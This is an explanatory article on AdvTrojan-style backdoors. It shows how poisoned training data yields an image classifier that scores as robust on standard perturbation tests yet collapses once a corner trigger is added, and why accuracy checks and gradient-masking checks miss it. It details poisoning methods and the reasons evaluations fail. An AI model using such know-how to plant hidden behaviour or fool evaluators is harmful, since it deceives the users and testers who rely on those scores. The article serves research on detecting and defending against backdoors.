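# Why a backdoored classifier can look robust to adversarial examples

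## What a robustness test measures and what a backdoor does

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Attackers have two main ways to make one fail. They can compute a small change to a picture, called an *adversarial perturbation*, that makes an unmodified classifier give a wrong answer. They can also tamper with the classifier to plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*.

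Adversarial examples and backdoors have separate tests, and a good result on one test can mislead people about the other attack. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers that withstood adversarial perturbations about as well as classifiers built to resist them. But the same kind of perturbation nearly always succeeded once the picture had a small square in its corner. They called the resistance without the square "fake robustness". A model can therefore pass a strong perturbation test and still fail once somebody adds one pattern.

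### The number a test reports

An *adversarial example* is an input that carries an adversarial perturbation and that the classifier gets wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such inputs are so easy to make. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Because this effect grows with the number of pixels, it can be large in an image even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough for the same method to work. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten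 digits, one type of network misread about 1% of ordinary test images and 89.4% of perturbed ones, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attack may make. Testers usually set it per pixel. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this budget in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, because they expect changes this small to leave the picture's true class the same. Any change in the classifier's answer then counts as an error.

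With $N$ test inputs $x_i$, their correct classes $y_i$ and a classifier $f$, the quantity that a user would like to know is

$$\text{exact robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an input scores 1 only if the classifier is right on the original and on every permitted variation of it. Checking them all is difficult because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by up to 8 whole steps in either direction, there are roughly $10^{3780}$ variations. Some methods are more efficient than brute force, but as Croce and colleagues note, the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody expects a method that stays practical for all large networks.

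A real test therefore checks only the perturbations that the attack found, not every possible one within the budget. The *robust accuracy* in a published table is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget, and it is an upper bound on the exact robust accuracy. If an attack makes the classifier get 40 out of 100 pictures wrong, the exact robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack might add ten more errors and lower the bound to 50%, but no later result can raise it.

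### How the attacks search

The usual attacks follow the gradient. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how badly the classifier does on an input, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the loss worse. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this information once. It moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

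$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. FGSM is cheap, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its design aims at speed and not at the best possible perturbation.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point affects the result. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.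 They noted that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima, which are small spots within the budget where the loss is far higher but which the search never reaches. A backdoor trigger within the budget could be such a spot.

PGD can also fail for two more ordinary reasons, identified by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Its fixed step size may suit one model and not another. The standard loss function also goes flat when a network is extremely confident, so the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The constant changes none of the network's answers, so the network is no more robust than before, even though it appears to be.

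Croce and Hein's remedy, *AutoAttack*, combines four attacks and needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the standard loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. RobustBench runs the four in sequence, applying each only to images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. When Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

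AutoAttack has become the standard, but results still depend on how the test is run. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close each came to the best result any attack had achieved. One self-adjusting PGD attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Results also depend on how a perturbation's size is measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several such measures and found a worst-case gap that averaged 23.5 percentage points.

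Whether a model "passes" a robustness test also depends on how other models score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 75.28% after AutoAttack. The mean robust accuracy of the 98 models there is 53.44%. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls even this narrow problem largely unsolved. A robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly typical for a robust model, and a backdoored classifier only has to match it to seem respectable.

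### Training for robustness, and proving it

The most successful way to raise a model's score on a robustness test is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the perturbed pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, the error rate on FGSM-perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misread 86% to 90% of the FGSM digits, because random changes to hundreds of pixels mostly cancel out.

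Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that this perturbation does little harm. If training could solve the inner part exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, and the model learns to resist the perturbations PGD finds. On CIFAR-10 their network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed pictures, by an average of 7.59 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison of the CIFAR-10 models with standard networks of the same or a closely related design.

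Attack-based tests don't guarantee robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that, for an adversarially trained model, we can usually say only that a specific attack found no adversarial examples. *Certified robustness* replaces the search with a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input alters the prediction. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a pessimistic one, so the exact value lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best attack.

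Cohen and colleagues' method, *randomized smoothing*, works for networks of any size. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, and lets the original classifier vote on them. The class with the most votes becomes the answer of the new, smoothed classifier. If the leading class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change within the radius

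$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and a slight move cannot overturn a clear majority. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is about 0.64. Because the tester estimates the probabilities from a finite sample, the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

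The radius here is a Euclidean distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A distance of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 steps in one pixel, or of 8 steps in each of a thousand pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the 49% to 56% by adding adversarial training.

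The theorem holds for any original classifier, including one with a planted backdoor. So no trigger that stays within the certified radius of a picture can change the smoothed classifier's answer there. The certificate does not cover triggers that go beyond the radius.

### What a backdoor adds

Liu and colleagues illustrate the ordinary kind of backdoor with a classifier that reads handwritten digits. It reads normal digits correctly, but when an image has a small black square in the bottom right corner, it reads the digit as a 7.

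An attacker can produce this behaviour by tampering with the training data, which is called *poisoning*. The attacker copies some training pictures, adds the square to the copies and labels them all "7". Training then minimises two losses together, one for ordinary pictures with their correct labels and one for pictures $x+t$, which contain the trigger $t$ and are labelled 7. The network learns both tasks with little conflict because the square is a simple and reliable cue.

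Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied a setting in which this could happen without the user's knowledge. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network sends the job to an outside trainer and gets the finished weights back. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on private test pictures. The user also fixes the network's design in advance, so the trainer cannot add a second network that watches for the trigger. Gu and colleagues asked whether changing the weights alone could make the network detect the trigger.

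In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST digit as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. The *backdoor success rate*, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, was at least 99.9% in every case. In a related experiment, they found filters in the network's first layer dedicated to detecting the trigger. The attack also worked outside the data set. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, a backdoored street-sign detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

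Clean accuracy cannot expose the backdoor because it is an average over ordinary test pictures, none of which contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner where the trigger goes is always dark in ordinary MNIST digits. A larger test set of the same kind would not help. A classifier can have a clean accuracy of 99.5% and a backdoor success rate of 100% at once, because the two figures describe different inputs.

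*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to plant a backdoor, including poisoning the training data, tampering with the weights of published models and even flipping single bits in a computer's memory. Some poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, which makes them harder to spot by inspection. Triggers range from stickers and spectacles to faint blended patterns and slight warps of the whole image.

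### Whether the test can reach the trigger

Clean accuracy is measured without triggered inputs, but a perturbation test also tries altered versions of the original pictures, so it might find the trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) observe in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that a triggered picture is itself an adversarial example. If $B(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, the size of the perturbation is the distance $\|B(x)-x\|$, which can be compared with the test's budget.

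A visible trigger usually falls outside the range of changes a robustness test covers. Turning a pixel from black to white moves it by 255 steps, about 32 times the budget of 8/255, so no attack that respects the budget will try it. In Euclidean distance, the same change has a size of 1.0, so a smoothing certificate with a radius of 1.5 around that picture would cover it, but one with a radius of 0.5 would not. A faint pattern that shifts every pixel by 5 steps lies well within 8/255. Whether a test covers a trigger therefore depends on the trigger and on how the tester measures size. How conspicuous the trigger looks to a person is a poor guide, because a slight warp may escape notice and still change the pixels along a sharp edge by far more than 8 steps.

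A robustness test can also miss a trigger that is within the perturbation budget, because an attack follows gradients and examines only a minute fraction of the permitted perturbations. What a good robustness score implies about backdoors therefore depends on whether the trigger is inside the region the test covers and, if it is, whether the test can find it. The first question arises with AdvTrojan, the attack of Liu and colleagues, which puts a square in the corner of the image. Cryptographic backdoors are the hardest case for the second, because their designers build them so that no efficient test can find them.

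## AdvTrojan: how a trigger switches off a classifier's robustness

Liu and colleagues designed AdvTrojan as a *combined attack*, which works only when a picture has both a trigger and an adversarial perturbation. An infected classifier still gives the right answer for a clean picture, or for one with only the trigger or only the perturbation. The attacker needs access to the training data to plant the backdoor, and later to the picture itself to add the trigger and the perturbation.

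The table compares this behaviour with that of three other classifiers. The entries are idealised, since even a good adversarially trained classifier gets many perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures wrong.

| Input | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier | Classifier with an ordinary backdoor | AdvTrojan classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | right | right | right | right |
| Perturbation only | wrong | right | wrong | right |
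| Trigger only | right | right | attacker's class | right |
| Trigger and perturbation | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The AdvTrojan classifier differs from the adversarially trained one only in the last row. Clean accuracy covers the first row and robust accuracy the second, so neither can distinguish the two models. The third row shows that adding the trigger alone doesn't expose the backdoor either. With an ordinary backdoor, anyone who discovers the trigger can confirm it by adding it to a few pictures and checking that the model assigns them all to the same class. That check finds nothing with AdvTrojan, because its trigger isn't tied to any class. The trigger makes the picture vulnerable to a perturbation, and the perturbation determines which wrong class the model predicts.

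### Two modes in one set of weights

Liu and colleagues define the infected classifier by comparison with two others. One is an ordinary classifier, $f_{\text{ord}}$, which is accurate on clean pictures and easy to fool with perturbations. The other is an adversarially trained classifier, $f_{\text{adv}}$. In simplified notation, the infected classifier should satisfy

$$f_{\text{infected}}(x)\approx\begin{cases} f_{\text{adv}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ does not contain the trigger,}\\ f_{\text{ord}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger.}\end{cases}$$

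Whether or not the input $x$ is perturbed, the model behaves like $f_{\text{adv}}$ without the trigger and like $f_{\text{ord}}$ with it. Both classify unperturbed pictures correctly, so the trigger alone does no harm. But only $f_{\text{adv}}$ resists perturbations, so a perturbation can make the model misclassify a picture that carries the trigger.

As in the networks of Gu and colleagues, the backdoor changes only the model's weights, not its architecture. Liu and colleagues report that poisoning the training data is enough to produce both the robust and the vulnerable mode. Roughly, the poisoned data teaches the model to copy an ordinary classifier's weakness on pictures with the trigger and to resist perturbations on all others, as an adversarially trained model does. A perturbation that would fool the ordinary classifier then also fools the infected one when the trigger is present.

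This "fake robustness" differs from the misleading scores that Croce and Hein traced to flat gradients, which a better attack would have corrected. By design, an AdvTrojan model resists perturbations of untriggered pictures, and a better attack on those pictures would not reveal its weakness. The score is accurate for the pictures in the test, but it is wrong to assume that it also holds for pictures with a square in the corner.

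### Robust and fragile features

Liu and colleagues draw on a theory about what classifiers learn to explain how one network can copy another's weakness and why a trigger can turn that weakness on and off. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary pictures contain some useful patterns that survive small perturbations and others that do not, and that ordinary training uses both.

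Their definitions are simplest for a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A *feature* is any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot g(x)\big]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is a *robust feature* if it stays useful after an attacker has changed the picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

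$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot g(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A *fragile feature* (a "non-robust feature" in the literature) helps the model classify clean pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse it so that it points to the wrong class. An ordinary loss function rewards robust and fragile features equally. The adversarial loss penalises the model for relying on anything that a perturbation can reverse, so Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to keep fragile features out of the classifier.

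*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows by calculation why an ordinary classifier would rely on such features. Its artificial data set has one robust feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and a large number $d$ of weak features. Each weak feature is random noise of standard deviation 1 with a slight tilt $\eta$ towards the correct label. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, one weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has it about 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise and keeps the tilt. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the robust feature. But if an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the tilt becomes −0.03 and the average has the right sign only about 0.1%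 of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of the robust feature, because that feature has a size of 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off on their data. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. They also prove that a standard linear method that minimises the ordinary loss reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy under attack. When it minimises the adversarial loss instead, it uses the robust feature and reaches 95% on both. These two solutions resemble the two modes of AdvTrojan.

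In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) extended the result to a small two-layer neural network. They modelled a picture as a set of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, fragile one that looks like noise to a person. They proved that ordinary training mainly teaches the network the fragile features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the robust ones. The same architecture can therefore end up robust or fragile, depending on how it is trained. AdvTrojan needs both states in one set of weights, which the theorem does not cover.

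The evidence from real pictures comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network on data that looks wrongly labelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign it to another class, and relabelled it as that class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unmodified, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new classes at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, it scored 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence because the robust features in that training set consistently pointed to the wrong class, so they could only hurt the network on the real test. The perturbations must therefore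 have carried genuine information about the classes.

The experiment also helps explain the copying in AdvTrojan. A network trained on another network's mistakes learned the fragile features behind them. The poisoned data in AdvTrojan has a similar effect, except that it ties what the network learns to pictures with the trigger.

In the model that Liu and colleagues propose, the infected classifier relies on robust features at all times and suppresses the fragile ones unless the trigger is present. In simplified form,

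$$\text{score}(x)=R(x)+s(x)\,F(x),$$

where $R$ is the contribution of the robust features, $F$ that of the fragile ones, and $s$ is a switch that equals 0 without the trigger and 1 with it. With $s=0$ the formula describes an adversarially trained classifier, and with $s=1$ an ordinary one.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with one robust and one fragile feature:

$$\text{score}=\text{robust feature}+\text{switch}\times 10\times\text{fragile feature}.$$

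A positive score means the classifier is right. The picture has a robust feature of 1 and a fragile feature of 0.1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.2, the perturbation budget. The factor of 10 represents the many weak features that an ordinary classifier adds together.

| Input | Robust feature | Fragile feature | Switch | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | right |
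| Perturbation only | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | right |
| Trigger only | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | right |
| Trigger and perturbation | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | wrong |

The second and fourth rows use the same perturbation. It reverses the fragile feature in both, but in the second row that feature has a weight of zero.

The trigger alone raises the score from 1 to 2, because it adds the fragile feature to the total, and that feature is evidence for the right class as long as nobody tampers with it. The higher score makes the triggered picture look safer than the clean one, but the trigger also makes the score fall faster under attack. A change of size $\delta$ in both features lowers the score by $11\delta$ with the trigger, compared with $\delta$ without it. The triggered score of 2 therefore reaches zero at $\delta=2/11$, or about 0.18, which is just within the budget of 0.2.

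A thorough tester might also let the attack move the switch, since in a real picture the trigger consists of pixels like any others. Suppose that the switch can take any value between 0 and 1, and that the attack on the clean picture may change all three quantities by up to $\delta$. For any $\delta$ above 0.1, the lowest score it can reach is

$$(1-\delta)+10\,\delta\,(0.1-\delta)=1-10\,\delta^2.$$

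At the budget of 0.2, the score is still 0.6, so the test passes. The attack can move the switch only a fifth of the way, and the score doesn't reach zero until about 0.32.

### A fixed boundary that appears to move

Liu and colleagues describe the trigger's effect in two ways that seem to conflict. In their introduction, the trigger moves an input close to the *decision boundary*, the surface that separates inputs assigned to one class from those assigned to another, and the perturbation pushes it across. Elsewhere, they draw the boundary as changing when the trigger appears, with the input staying in place.

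Adding the trigger, a square, to a picture does not change the classifier's weights, so the decision boundary stays fixed in the space of all possible pictures. The trigger instead moves the picture closer to that boundary. In the worked example, the full space has three dimensions (robust feature, fragile feature and switch), and the boundary is the curved surface where the score equals zero. This surface is about 0.32 from the clean picture and about 0.18 from the triggered one, so the same attack with a budget of 0.2 fails on the clean picture but succeeds on the triggered one.

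The boundary seems to move when the switch flips if we plot only the two features. With the switch at 0, the classifier gives the right answer whenever the robust feature is positive, and the boundary is a straight line that ignores the fragile feature. With the switch at 1, the boundary is a steeply tilted line on which the robust feature equals minus ten times the fragile one. Both lines are slices through one surface in the space that includes the switch. The slices suit the two-mode definition, but the full surface better shows what a robustness test covers, because the test checks a small region around each clean picture and the triggered pictures lie outside it.

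As with a smoothing certificate, no trigger can change a model's answer while the input containing it stays within the region where the model is robust. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes this point about backdoors in general. In AdvTrojan, the trigger and the perturbation together must therefore move the picture out of the robust region, although the perturbation alone leaves it inside.

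A trigger's size also limits how far it can move a picture toward the classifier's decision boundary. If a triggered picture lies within 0.2 of the boundary, the clean picture lies within 0.2 plus the size of the trigger. A very small trigger therefore cannot reduce a wide safety margin to almost nothing. This limit matters little for a square that turns black pixels white, because that is a large change.

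*Amplification trojan network* (2023) describes a related attack in which an extra component implanted in a classifier amplifies the effect of adversarial perturbations. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for as small a perturbation as possible, fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on every picture both with and without the component. The perturbations had an average Euclidean size of 0.184 without it and 0.0497 with it, a little over a quarter as large. The design differs from AdvTrojan's, but the result indicates roughly how much planted behaviour can shrink the distance to the decision boundary in a real network.

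### Evidence from inside the network

If a trigger works as a switch, its effect should show in the network's *internal features*, the numbers it computes from a picture before its last layer turns them into a class. Liu and colleagues tested this by gradually increasing the trigger's intensity from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (the full trigger). They measured the change in internal features by *cosine distance*, which is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They did this with 128 examples on an infected classifier, an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one. A square in the corner alters any network's internal features somewhat, and the two uninfected classifiers show how much of the change comes from the square itself.

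In the infected classifier, the distance rose sharply at a trigger intensity of 0.6 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in the same format. On CIFAR-10 it rose sharply only after 0.8. If the switch opened in proportion to the trigger, as in the worked example, the distance would probably change more steadily. The measurements suggest something closer to a threshold, with the trigger having little effect until it is strong enough to change the network's internal state quickly.

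The threshold also limits what a robustness test could find. For a pixel that the full trigger turns from black to white, an intensity of 0.6 means a change of 153 steps out of 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps corresponds to an intensity of about 0.03. Even the much larger budget of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST is less than half the threshold. An attack within these budgets can add a faint copy of the trigger, but the copy is too weak to switch off the classifier's robustness. If the internal features hardly respond at low intensities, the gradient also does little to steer the attack toward a stronger copy.

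The experiment is good evidence that the infected network responds to the trigger in a switch-like way, but weaker evidence for the claim about fragile features. An ordinary backdoored network should also change internally when its trigger appears, and Gu and colleagues found filters in theirs that only detected the trigger. Cosine distance measures how much the internal features change direction, but it cannot identify which features caused the change. The four-case behaviour fits the feature explanation well, but it would also fit any other mechanism that makes the network behave like an ordinary classifier when the trigger is present.

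### How far the feature explanation holds

The explanation also has the same limits as the theory behind it. Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed that theory, noted that adversarial examples may have causes other than fragile features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common these exceptions are. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, it had probably altered a pattern in the data that all the networks use. If only the original failed, they counted the error as an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the original's weights.

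For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 39.6% of the successful adversarial examples had little effect on the copies at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. The feature theory therefore explains almost all of an ordinary classifier's errors at 8/255, the usual budget, and AdvTrojan's trigger is supposed to bring back this ordinary behavior. The theory explains a smaller share of the adversarially trained classifier's errors, since 36.6% of the successful adversarial examples at 8/255 had little effect on the copies. Crawford and colleagues also found that adversarial training protects a model against bugs as well as attacks on fragile features. A trigger that cancels this training might bring back both weaknesses, but the formula with a single switch covers only one.

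AdvTrojan is more likely to copy fragile features than blind spots peculiar to one network. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with relabelled pictures and got 62.0% test accuracy with random labels. When they built the perturbations so that they would not affect other networks, accuracy fell to 11.3%, barely above guessing. A network apparently learns very little about the classes from blind spots peculiar to another network. This indirectly supports Liu and colleagues' account. A more direct test would be to check whether perturbations that fool the infected classifier on triggered pictures also fool ordinary classifiers that had no part in its training.

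Researchers also dispute whether features divide neatly into robust and fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues built a second data set with only the features that an adversarially trained model uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether fragile features are truly useful. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the "robust" data set, the classifier trained on it had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Most of the errors at 8/255 came from fragile features that had got back into the data set. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, so a data set cannot contain the first without the second. If they are right, $R$ and $F$ in the formula overlap, and no trigger could switch one off without affecting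 the other. The formula would then describe how the classifier behaves, but its terms would not correspond to separate parts of the classifier.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, discuss a different theory based on *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Features that share neurons usually interfere with one another only slightly, but an attacker can change many features slightly at once so that the small effects add up. In very simple networks with 100 features and 20 internal units, more superposition made the model easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, also showed signs of less superposition.

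The two theories may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of simple network on artificial data with 30 strong features, standing in for robust ones, and 70 weak features, standing in for fragile ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at two of them. This result is suggestive at best for real image classifiers, because these networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, and the strong and weak features differ only in size.

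It does point to a possible difference between an AdvTrojan model and a truly robust one. In Elimadi's simple networks, adversarial training removes fragile features altogether. Under Liu and colleagues' model, an AdvTrojan network can only suppress those features, because it relies on them whenever the trigger appears. If the simple networks are a fair guide, an infected classifier would still contain features that a truly robust one lacks, even while it processes clean pictures and gives the same answers.

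## What standard tests reported about the AdvTrojan classifier

A user who receives a classifier normally sees its answers but not its internal features. An AdvTrojan classifier should answer like a robust one until the trigger appears. To measure how closely it does, Liu and colleagues trained infected classifiers on several data sets and compared them with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. They also ran the backdoor detectors that a careful user might have tried in 2021.

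### Accuracy with and without the trigger

The AdvTrojan experiments used LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet, a deeper design that is still common, for CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square. Poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the most common rates were 1% and 5%. Each poisoned example was labelled with the scores that an ordinary classifier had given the picture, instead of the usual single class name, so somebody who inspected the data could notice it.

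Liu and colleagues computed the perturbations with PGD. The budgets and step sizes below are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8/255 |
| Size of each step | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2/255 |
| Number of steps | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Accuracy on perturbed pictures | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
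| Accuracy under the combined attack | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |

As a control, the perturbed pictures also contained the trigger, but at a random place. This tested whether any white square makes a picture easier to attack, for instance by covering part of the object. The classifier was far more accurate on these pictures than under the combined attack, so the backdoor must have caused the collapse in accuracy.

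The control also implies that the backdoor responds to the square's position. Yet Liu and colleagues report that, in repeated tests, the attack was "not sensitive to the location" of the trigger. Both can be true if the attacker can choose any position before training but must then keep the trigger there.

The table has no row for the trigger alone. However, the paper reports that adding triggers of different strengths to unperturbed pictures did not change the accuracy of the infected classifier or the two uninfected ones.

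On all three data sets, the infected classifier and the adversarially trained one had nearly the same accuracy on both clean and perturbed pictures. Users rarely have an adversarially trained counterpart to compare with, so they are more likely to look at published scores. On CIFAR-10, the infected classifier's 39.82% accuracy on perturbed pictures is below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. It is also well below the leaderboard's mean of 53.44%, even though the leaderboard uses a stronger attack, AutoAttack. The misplaced square may have lowered the classifier's accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that a backdoored classifier can match an adversarially trained one of the same modest quality. It is unknown whether the same poisoning works on the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

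### Checking for hidden gradients

A classifier can survive a gradient-based attack merely because its gradient is flat or misleading, as in the overconfident networks that Croce and Hein studied. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. If gradient masking explained the infected classifier's robustness, a stronger perturbation test would expose the weakness even if the tester didn't know the trigger.

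Liu and colleagues checked for masking in two ways. They ran PGD with 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, and accuracy on perturbed pictures eventually levelled off. Under the combined attack, accuracy was almost zero with more than one step. They also raised the budget gradually from zero to the value in the table. Accuracy on perturbed pictures fell steadily, which they took as evidence that the attack was getting useful directions from the gradient.

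The flat curve suggests that many more steps of the same attack would not have changed the 7-step result on CIFAR-10 much. It is weaker evidence against gradient masking, because an attack whose gradient has rounded to zero gets no further in a thousand steps than in seven.

The test of different budgets was inconclusive because none was larger than the one used in training. On MNIST, the largest budget tested was 0.3. Very large budgets make a good check because the correct result is known in advance. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so accuracy under a working attack must fall to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is failing to find perturbations that must exist.

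Another useful check would have been to apply perturbations computed on a different classifier to pictures without the trigger. Such perturbations don't depend on the infected classifier's gradient, so masking that gradient cannot stop them. Liu and colleagues report such a test only for pictures with the trigger.

Checks beyond the original researchers' own would be useful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Their inventors had already tested them with attacks adapted to each design, but had missed the weaknesses. Masking is still unlikely to explain all of AdvTrojan's apparent robustness, because its training includes ordinary adversarial training on pictures without the trigger.

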